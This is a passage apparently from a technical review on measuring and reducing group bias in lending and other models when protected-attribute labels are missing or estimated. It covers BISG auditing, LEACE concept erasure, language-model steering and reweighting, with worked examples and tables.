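
The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau used BISG to support a $98 million fine against a major car-loan company. Critics objected that the method exaggerates racial gaps. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) explains why this can happen. Auditors commonly assign a person to a group if their estimated probability of belonging to it is above a threshold, and drop everyone else. This works badly if mistakes in assigning groups are related to the decisions being audited.

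In Chen and colleagues' examples, a bank serves two neighbourhoods of 100 people each. Group A makes up 70% of the richer neighbourhood and 30% of the poorer one, and the auditor assigns everyone to the majority group where they live. They propose instead counting each person partly in both groups, so someone with a 70% chance of belonging to A counts as 0.7 of a person in A and 0.3 in B. The first two policies below are theirs. The third is added here, and in it the bank favours group A within each neighbourhood. Gaps are in percentage points.

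| Approval rates | Real gap | Gap with assigned groups | Gap with weighted groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Richer area 100%, poorer area 0% | 40 | 100 | 40 |
| Richer area A 70%, B 80%; poorer area A 20%, B 30% | 10 | 46 | 18 |
| Richer area A 80%, B 60%; poorer area A 40%, B 20% | 36 | 48 | 19 |

The weighted estimate is exact only if neighbours from different groups get the same treatment. It misses almost half the gap in the third row, where the bank treats them differently. This is a serious weakness, because an auditor most needs to find cases where similar neighbours are treated differently. On real mortgage data, Chen and colleagues found that weighting tended to understate the gap, while assigning groups usually overstated it. The size of the overstatement varied a lot with the threshold.

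Weighting works better when the estimated probabilities draw on more information. Diana and colleagues note that for demographic parity it becomes exact if the probabilities are correct and account for every input the model uses. People with identical inputs then get identical decisions, so weighting misses no difference in treatment. But learning those probabilities requires labelled data that include all of the inputs.

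### When the estimate hides a gap

If mistakes about people's groups are unrelated to the decisions, they make a gap look smaller. Suppose that the real gap is 20 points, that 20% of the people an auditor labels A belong to B, and that 30% of those labelled B belong to A. The measured gap shrinks by the sum of the two error rates, 50%, so the auditor will measure a gap of 10 points.

In *Weak Proxies are Sufficient and Preferable for Fairness with Missing Sensitive Attributes*, Zhu, Yao and colleagues (2022) predicted race from surnames in the COMPAS data. Some models then appeared to have a disparity of 0.02, but the real figure was above 0.10. The estimates also made random forests look fairer than decision trees, although they were less fair, so a developer relying on these estimates would have chosen the wrong model.

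Zhu and colleagues advise trusting a direct estimate only if the group predictor is accurate and the real gap is small. The second condition is hard to apply, because the auditor is trying to find out the size of the gap. They suggest judging it roughly from the history of the field.

One proposed correction uses three inaccurate predictors of the group. With two groups, three predictors can produce eight patterns of guesses, such as A, A, B. If the predictors make their mistakes independently, the auditor can work out how often they are wrong from the frequencies of these patterns. The auditor does this separately for people who were approved and people who were rejected, then reverses the effect of the errors. In tests on COMPAS and on photographs of celebrities, the corrected estimates were significantly more accurate, even with predictors that were right only about 69% of the time.

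Independence is hard to achieve in practice. Three predictors that all rely on surnames will tend to be wrong about the same people, so the correction will underestimate the predictors' errors.

Equalising results across estimated groups can also leave a real gap, as *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression* proved in May 2026. Here is the first of its two counterexamples, expressed as loan applications with scores out of 100:

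| | Below 50 | 50 to 75 | Above 75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 80 people | none | 20 people |
| Group B | none | 60 people | 40 people |

The best guess from the score puts everyone below 50 in group A and everyone else in group B, which is right for 180 of the 200 people. Suppose the bank approves the top half of each guessed group. It approves 40 of the 80 it labelled A and 60 of the 120 it labelled B, so the measured gap is zero. But those 60 include all 20 of the mislabelled people from group A, because they have high scores. The bank has therefore approved 60% of group A and 40% of group B.

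In the second counterexample, a correction is perfectly fair when it uses people's real groups. With guessed groups instead, 25% of one group and 50% of the other end up in the top half of the score range.

Such failures aren't inevitable. Kenfack and colleagues found that enforcing fairness across predicted groups can still reduce unfairness between the real ones, though with a worse trade-off between fairness and accuracy than real labels give. They could check their results against real labels, but a lender that relies entirely on estimates can't. A better group predictor doesn't necessarily solve this problem, because the most accurate predictor doesn't always give the most accurate estimate of bias, according to a study by Awasthi and others that Kenfack and colleagues cite.

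### Using a small labelled sample

A lender could instead collect group labels for some of its applicants and measure the gap in approval rates between groups, but a small sample gives an imprecise estimate. If approval rates are around 50% to 60%, a gap measured from 200 people in each group has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. Reducing that to 2 points would take more than 9,000 people in total.

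Elzayn, Black and colleagues, in *Estimating and Implementing Conventional Fairness Metrics With Probabilistic Protected Features*, combine a small labelled sample with BISG estimates for everyone else. They calculate two estimates of the gap and prove that, under certain conditions, the real gap is between them.

Suppose group A makes up 90% of applicants in the north of a city and 10% in the south, with 100 applicants from each area. In the north, the bank approves 70% of group A and 50% of group B. In the south, it approves 60% and 40%. The real citywide gap is 28 points. The first, weighted estimate is 21 points. The second extrapolates from the difference between the two areas. Approval is 68% in the north and 42% in the south, so an 80-point difference in group A's share goes with a 26-point difference in approval. At that rate, a 100-point difference would go with a gap of 32.5 points.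 The real gap lies between the two estimates.

This works because two patterns agree. Among neighbours, the bank favours group A, and within each group it favours people who live in the north. If the patterns conflict, the estimates can both be too high or both be too low. In the second row of the table of lending policies, for example, they would be 18 and 115 points, both above the real gap of 10. The labelled sample is used to check whether the patterns agree, which takes far fewer people than measuring a small gap precisely. On voter records and the COMPAS data, the resulting range was up to 5.5 times narrower than with previous methods.

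Elzayn and colleagues describe two organisations that have obtained labels this way. Meta worked with the polling company YouGov to ask users about their race. Researchers studying the US Internal Revenue Service, which doesn't record taxpayers' race, matched some taxpayers to public voter records that do. The method assumes that the labelled people come from the same population as everyone else, but people who answer a survey or register to vote may not be typical.

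| Source of group labels | Main cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Ask everyone | Secure storage, legal risk and the need for people's trust | People who refuse to answer may differ from the rest |
| Label a sample | A survey, or matching with other records | Too imprecise for small gaps unless combined with estimates |
| Estimate from surname and address | Very little, since most firms already have both | Errors can hide or exaggerate a gap, and nobody can check without real labels |

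Asking everyone which group they belong to gives the best evidence where it is legal and most people answer. Where that isn't possible, combining a labelled sample with estimates seems much safer than using estimates alone. The extra work is modest compared with the harm of correcting a gap that doesn't exist or missing one that does.

### The privacy objection

Many people don't want a bank or an online platform to know their race or religion, and a list of such labels can do serious harm if it leaks or if someone uses it for another purpose. Estimating the labels doesn't avoid the problem, because the firm then infers something people never chose to disclose. But a firm without these labels can still run a model that treats groups differently, and the people affected are less likely to find out.

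Zhu and colleagues' own correction weakens their argument that firms should deliberately use inaccurate predictors because an unreliable guess reveals less about any one person. If three predictors are each right 69% of the time and make independent mistakes, a majority vote is right about 77% of the time. Anyone who obtains all three sets of guesses can therefore learn more than they could from any one set.

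Other approaches keep the labels away from the firm. Diana et al. and Kenfack et al. both point to proposals in which a trusted third party holds them. Another option is secure multiparty computation, which lets several parties calculate a joint result without showing one another their data. Meta used this method to protect its survey answers.

Differential privacy protects people by adding random noise. In a simple version called randomised response, a device reports each person's real group 75% of the time and the other group 25% of the time. No single answer reveals much, but the auditor knows the error rate exactly. With two equally large groups, the measured gap will be half the real one on average, so the auditor can double it. Unlike the errors in BISG, these errors don't depend on where people live or whether they got a loan, so the correction is reliable. However, the auditor needs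 about four times as many people to get the same precision.

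## Reducing dependence on the group without a list

An audit can show that a model treats two groups differently, but the firm still has to change the model. If the firm has group labels for its training data, it can use them to reduce dependence on the group without naming any proxies. It can search for the fairest of many equally accurate models, change how the model is trained, or alter the training data. Most of these methods stop using the labels once training ends, so the firm doesn't need to know a new applicant's group.

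### Constraining the gap or averaging out the group

The most direct remedy is to penalise or limit the difference between the groups during training. The model is trained to minimise either its prediction error plus a multiple of that difference, or its prediction error alone while keeping the difference within a limit.

The alternative that Pope and Sydnor proposed in 2011 has two steps. The firm trains a model $f(x, s)$ on the ordinary features $x$ and the group $s$. When it scores an applicant, it ignores the applicant's own group and averages the model's predictions over all groups, weighted by their shares of the population:

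$$\bar f(x) = \sum_s P(S=s)\, f(x,s).$$

Including the group in training means other features don't have to stand in for it. Yang and Dobbie favour the same kind of approach for pretrial algorithms, using race to estimate the weights but not to make the predictions.

Suppose a bank's loan officers marked applicants down both for gaps in employment and for belonging to group B:

$$\text{decision} = -0.6 \times \text{employment gaps} - 0.4 \times \text{group},$$

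where group is −1 for A and +1 for B. As in the earlier example, postcode correlates with the group at 0.6 and employment gaps at 0.5, and the two are unrelated within each group. A linear regression trained on these decisions gives the following results:

| Method | Weight on postcode | Weight on employment gaps | Covariance with group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training without the group | −0.20 | −0.74 | −0.49 |
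| Postcode removed | none | −0.80 | −0.40 |
| Predictions forced to be uncorrelated with the group | 0.31 | −0.38 | 0 |
| Group included, then averaged out | 0 | −0.60 | −0.30 |

When the group is left out, ordinary training spreads its effect over both employment gaps and postcode. Averaging out restores the weight that employment gaps had in the real decisions and gives postcode no weight. A covariance of −0.30 remains because group B has longer employment gaps on average. Whether the bank should accept it depends on whether employment gaps are a fair reason to reject someone.

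The direct constraint also removes that difference, but it does so by favouring people from certain postcodes, much as Lipton and colleagues' constrained model favoured people with long hair.

Averaging out can also make a model depend more on the group. In the earlier example of an employer whose test understates group B's merit, a model that includes the group gives it a weight of 0.5, which exactly corrects the test. Averaging out discards this correction and leaves the raw test score, whose covariance with the group is −0.50, compared with −0.26 for ordinary training on the test and postcode. The method treats the group's own effect as bias, which is right when past decisions were unfair but wrong when that effect corrects for an unfair input.

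A direct constraint would close the gap in that example, but the predictions would explain only 63% of the variation in merit, compared with 82% for ordinary training.

Constraints can lower accuracy for the people they are supposed to help. In *Fairness without Demographics through Adversarially Reweighted Learning* (2020), Lahoti, Beutel and colleagues tested Min-Diff, which penalizes differences between groups, using labels for race and sex. On the Adult data, the overall AUC fell from 0.898 to 0.847, and the AUC for the worst-served group fell from 0.867 to 0.835. Both figures also fell on COMPAS but rose slightly on LSAC. The remaining gaps in false positive rates were 2 to 5 percentage points between the sexes and 1 to 19 points between races.

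### Hiding the group from an adversary

Adversarial training, which FairVGNN uses for graphs, changes a model's representation until an adversary can no longer predict the group from it. But a different adversary may still be able to. For example, if the adversary used in training was a small neural network, a larger one trained later may still predict the group.

Hiding the group can also reduce accuracy. Jones and colleagues' proof, described earlier, implies that hiding the group can't make a model more accurate on the same population it was trained on. They checked this with an adversarial method on five medical image datasets. Across 11 combinations of dataset and protected attribute, hiding the group never clearly raised accuracy for either group.

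Jones and colleagues then gave the training data one of three artificial biases. For one group only, they removed some cases, altered the images or changed the diagnoses. They tested the models on data without these biases, where hiding the group should be most likely to help.

It improved accuracy for the disadvantaged group only when Jones and colleagues had altered the images and the group was easy to recognise. It brought little benefit when cases were missing or diagnoses were wrong. When the group was hard to recognise, it often made the model much less accurate for both groups. Jones and colleagues suggest that signs of the group and signs of disease may be more entangled in such images, so removing the signs of the group also damages the signs of disease.

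This limits the value of adversarial training more than the proof does. A hospital would need to know how its data are biased before it could expect a benefit, and real biases are rarely as simple as the ones in the experiment. But the proof and the tests concern accuracy, and a firm that wants equal approval rates may still accept a less accurate model to get them.

### Erasing the group from a representation

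A firm can also edit a representation after the model has produced it, which takes much less computation than retraining the model. *LEACE* (2023) introduced the best-known method for this, least-squares concept erasure (LEACE). The firm needs group labels to work out the edit, but not to apply it to new people.

LEACE makes the smallest change that gives both groups the same average on every number in the representation. For two groups, its formula reduces to

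$$x_j' = x_j - \frac{\mathrm{cov}(x_j, S)}{R^2}\,\hat S,$$

where $S$ is the group, rescaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. $\hat S$ is the best linear guess at $S$ from the whole representation, and $R^2$ is the share of the variation in $S$ that this guess explains. In the bank example, $\hat S$ is 0.49 times postcode plus 0.35 times employment gaps, and $R^2$ is 0.47. LEACE subtracts $1.27\,\hat S$ from postcode and $1.06\,\hat S$ from employment gaps. A linear regression on the results makes the same predictions as the directly constrained regression in the table.

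Once the averages are equal, no linear model can predict the group better than guessing the same group for everyone. This guarantee covers only the data used to compute the edit, and it doesn't cover nonlinear models.

He, Li and colleagues (2026) tested both limits in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, using photographs of celebrities, four image models and 85 pairs of yes-or-no attributes, such as whether someone was smiling. In each pair, one attribute was the task and the other was the information to hide. After LEACE, a linear classifier tested on the data used for fitting had an AUC of exactly 0.5. On new people, linear classifiers averaged 0.54 to 0.55, so they could recover a little of the hidden information. Neural networks averaged 0.86 to 0.90.

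*Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) reports that a classifier could still identify gender from word representations 96% of the time after LEACE. Two nonlinear methods, FaRM and KRaM, reduced this to 53% and 54%, close to guessing. But they damaged the representations more. On a standard test of word similarity, the score was 0.70 originally, 0.69 after LEACE, 0.57 after FaRM and 0.58 after KRaM.

### The cost of equal averages

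When the outcome is more common in one group, equalising the groups' average scores means scoring people with the same outcome differently. Suppose 60% of group A and 40% of group B would repay a loan, and in each group repayers score 20 points higher on average than defaulters. If the model treats people with the same outcome alike, group A averages 4 points more than group B. To equalise the averages, the model must give members of group B 4 points more than members of group A with the same outcome.

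He and colleagues prove that every informative linear score faces this conflict if the outcome and the group are associated. They measured the conflict using 19,237 chest X-rays from a New Zealand hospital. The task was to detect a collapsed lung while hiding whether the patient had a chest tube, which is a treatment for it. Of the X-rays with a tube, 88% showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of the others. A chest tube is not a protected attribute, but the same conflict arises when a disease is much more common in one group.

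They compared LEACE with their own variant, TC-LEACE, which equalises the averages separately among people with the disease and among people without it.

| Representation | AUC for collapsed lung, linear model | AUC for collapsed lung, neural network | AUC for chest tube among patients with the same diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.907 | 0.918 | 0.870 |
| After LEACE | 0.731 | 0.897 | 0.771 |
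| After TC-LEACE | 0.865 | 0.903 | 0.767 |

LEACE made the linear model much worse at its task, yet an attacker who knew the diagnosis could still often tell who had a tube. TC-LEACE protected patients about equally well and reduced the model's performance much less. By design, it leaves a difference between the groups' overall averages, so it suits a firm that wants equal opportunity better than one that wants demographic parity. On the celebrity photographs, where most pairs of attributes were only weakly associated, TC-LEACE's advantage was not statistically significant overall.

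A simpler edit uses each person's group label to subtract the average difference between the groups, as does the version of LEACE that requires everyone's label. On the X-rays, this did harm by making the tube easier for a neural network to detect among patients with the same diagnosis, raising the AUC by 0.07 to 0.14 compared with the original representations. Much of the average difference came from the diagnosis, so subtracting all of it overcorrected among patients with the same diagnosis.

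### Editing a language model's representation of race

Karvonen and Marks used a similar edit to reduce the hiring gaps they had found in language models. At each layer of a model, they averaged its internal numbers over prompts with names from one group, did the same for the other group, and took the difference. After rescaling, this gave a direction $u$ for race and another for gender. They then moved every internal state $v$ to the midpoint $b$ between the groups along each direction:

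$$v' = v - (\langle v, u\rangle - b)\,u.$$

Here $\langle v,u\rangle$ measures how far the state lies along the direction. *MidSteer* (2026) proves that a basic edit in this family is a special case of LEACE, which suggests that such edits also miss nonlinear information.

Even so, in four open models, the edit reduced gaps in interview rates of up to 11 percentage points to below 2.5 points, and usually below 1. The directions came from artificial scenarios, but the edit also worked on real résumés, including those where only the candidate's college hinted at their race. When the models were already unbiased, the edit changed their average acceptance rates by at most 1.8 points.

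Setting the race and gender components to the midpoint lowered scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by 0.1 points for Mistral Small and 3.7 points for Gemma-3 12B. Setting them to zero instead left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers.

It is unclear how widely the results apply. The tests used names and colleges but not dialect, where Törnberg found much larger gaps. Karvonen and Marks also cite an earlier experiment by Nguyen and Tan, whose edit removed about half of the racial bias in two small models but transferred poorly to prompts with a different format. A firm also needs access to the model's internals to make these edits, and companies that rent a commercial model usually don't have it.

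### Adjusting one feature instead of removing it

Sharma's feature adjuster is for lenders who have found a revealing feature but don't want to lose its predictive value. It adds a correction to the feature, calculated from the applicant's other features:

$$x_{\text{adjusted}} = x_{\text{proxy}} + g(x_{\text{other}}).$$

The lender trains $g$ to minimise the largest share of group members in any region of the adjusted feature, while keeping the corrections small. That share jumps when people move between regions, so training uses a smooth approximation in which each person belongs partly to several regions.

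Sharma tested this on the Californian census data in which low educational attainment partly revealed membership of "some other race". The model predicted whether someone earned over $50,000, and removing educational attainment lowered its AUC from 0.896 to 0.887. The table shows how much of the feature's small benefit each version kept.

| Version of the feature | Largest share of group members in any region | Benefit kept |
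|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.294 | 100% |
| Adjusted, very small corrections | 0.291 | 98% |
| Adjusted, small corrections | 0.240 | 89% |
| Adjusted, larger corrections | 0.161 | 77% |
| Adjusted, largest corrections | 0.140 | 51% |
| Moderate random noise added | 0.256 | 11% |
| Removed | 0.114 | 0% |

The adjuster clearly beats adding noise, but its correction depends only on features the model can also see. A flexible enough model could learn the correction, subtract it and recover the original feature, so the adjustment turns a simple proxy into a complex one and the total information about the group stays the same. Sharma acknowledges that the method doesn't address complex proxies. The tests don't measure gaps in the model's predictions, so they don't show whether the adjustment made the model fairer.

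### Remedies without group labels

A firm without group labels can try to improve the model for the people it serves worst. Lahoti and colleagues' method, adversarially reweighted learning, alternates between two steps. An adversary identifies kinds of people on whom the model makes large errors and gives them more weight, and then the model retrains to do better on them. The adversary uses only the features and the true outcome.

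| Dataset | Lowest AUC of any group, ordinary training | Lowest AUC, reweighted | AUC for the smallest group, ordinary training | AUC for the smallest group, reweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.867 | 0.881 | 0.875 | 0.942 |
| LSAC | 0.790 | 0.798 | 0.824 | 0.832 |
| COMPAS | 0.674 | 0.658 | 0.774 | 0.785 |

On Adult and LSAC, it also did better for the worst-served group than weighting people by how rare their real group is. Lahoti and colleagues explain that weighting by rarity gives more weight to everyone in a small group, whether or not the model makes mistakes on them.

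They attribute the weaker COMPAS results partly to groups being harder to identify there. A linear model predicted race with 90% accuracy on Adult and 94% on LSAC, but only 61% on COMPAS. About 85% of the people in Adult are white, so always guessing "white" would already be about 85% accurate on that dataset. Wrong labels are another problem, because the adversary can't distinguish the model's errors from errors in the recorded outcomes.

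This method therefore relies on the same traces of the group that a proxy list is meant to remove. It may also miss the group the firm is worried about. If a model is equally accurate for both groups but approves far fewer people in group B, the adversary's objective does not favor giving group B more weight.

*Fairness Constraints in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models* (Lin and Booth, 2026) reports that reweighting widened the demographic parity gap from 0.089 to 0.141 on Adult and from 0.171 to 0.286 on COMPAS. The gaps in error rates shrank a little. A firm that needs equal approval rates should not expect reweighting to provide them.

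Ni and colleagues found that, when training data are biased, gaps between groups tend to be larger among a model's most confident predictions. Their knowledge-sharing method therefore trains one model on the confident cases and another on the uncertain ones, and has the first learn from the second. On COMPAS, this left a smaller gap than FairRF did, but the gap was still large. A firm without labels couldn't tell whether its own gap had shrunk.

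Lin and Booth try to reconstruct the groups from patterns in the data. They assume the population is a mixture of hidden groups, each with its own typical values for certain features, and estimate the probability that each person belongs to each group. They then remove the part of every feature that can be predicted from these probabilities, and penalise any remaining link between the model's predictions and the estimated groups.

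The method still needs candidate proxies. On Adult, Lin and Booth used age, relationship and marital status, the same expert list that Zhao and colleagues used for FairRF. With two hidden groups, the method needs at least three yes-or-no features, and even three may not be enough. A single feature gives only the overall share of people who answer yes, but the method would have to work out three numbers, the size of one group and the share who answer yes in each group.

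The groups the method finds may not be the protected ones. Its estimates predicted gender on Adult with an AUC of 0.70, whereas Ceccon and colleagues reached 0.93 with a model trained on labels. The patterns in age and family status may just reflect marital status. The AUC for the protected attribute was 0.62 on COMPAS and 0.57 on a set of heart recordings.

On COMPAS, the method reduced the gap in error rates from 0.242 to 0.130, which matches what Lin and Booth got when they reran FairRF. Its parity results are harder to interpret because they measure the difference between estimated groups. One suggested rule for choosing among candidate proxies is to pick the one whose estimated groups differ least, but a random division of the population would also do well by that rule.

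*Debiasing Without Protected Attributes* (2026) applies a related idea to language models, using textual profiles instead of group labels to estimate what to erase from the representation. In its main setting, it erases 50 directions, many more than a method with labels for two groups would need. The study therefore compares the results with those from erasing 50 random directions, which helps distinguish a real reduction in bias from general damage to the representation.

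### Deciding which effects are unfair

None of these methods can identify which differences between groups are unfair. Jones and colleagues argue that an expert has to judge each case, because some differences in disease between groups have biological causes.

Causal methods make that judgement explicit. In *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, Kilbertus and colleagues (2017) start with a diagram of what causes what. Someone then has to say which paths from the group to the decision are unacceptable. A path may be acceptable if it passes through a "resolving" variable, such as an applicant's choice of university department. If a path passes through a variable someone has named as a proxy, changing that proxy should not change the decision.

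This requirement can produce a very different model than removing the proxy would. Suppose a bank's model gives employment gaps a weight of −0.6, and moving someone one unit up the postcode scale would lengthen their employment gaps by 0.2 units because there are fewer employers nearby. The move would then lower their score by 0.12 through employment gaps. To cancel this effect, the bank has to keep postcode in the model and give it a weight of +0.12.

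But perhaps family wealth affects both where people live and how long they are out of work, and the postcode itself has no effect. The correct weight is then zero. If the bank has no data on wealth, its records can look identical in both cases. The bank needs someone who knows how neighbourhoods affect employment, or a study that can tell the two explanations apart.

This approach therefore depends on domain knowledge as much as a proxy list does, and that knowledge can be wrong in the same ways. A diagram that leaves out an important path will miss discrimination through that path. But a diagram lets other people see and dispute its assumptions, while a list records only which features someone found suspicious.

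| Remedy | What it needs | What it guarantees | Known failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct constraint | Group labels in training | A limit on the chosen gap in the training data | Can lower accuracy for every group or reward irrelevant features |
| Including the group, then averaging it out | Group labels in training | An applicant's own group doesn't directly affect the score | Discards useful corrections when an input is biased |
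| Adversarial training | Group labels in training | Nothing beyond the adversary it was trained against | A stronger classifier may still find the group |
| LEACE | Group labels for a sample | No linear model can find the group in the data used for fitting | Neural networks can often find it |
| Editing a language model | Example prompts for each group and access to the model's internals | Nothing for new kinds of prompt | May not transfer, and can reduce general ability |
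| Feature adjuster | Group labels in training and a flagged feature | Nothing for the model's predictions | A flexible model could undo the correction |
| Adversarial reweighting | No group labels | Nothing for any particular group | Can miss the group of interest and widen the parity gap |
| Knowledge sharing | No group labels | Nothing for any particular group | Large gaps can remain |
| Latent-group mixture | Candidate proxies but no group labels | At most, a limit on dependence on the estimated groups | The estimated groups may not match the protected ones |
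| Causal constraint | A causal diagram and a judgement about which paths are unfair | The named proxy has no effect on decisions, if the diagram is right | A wrong diagram leads to the wrong correction |
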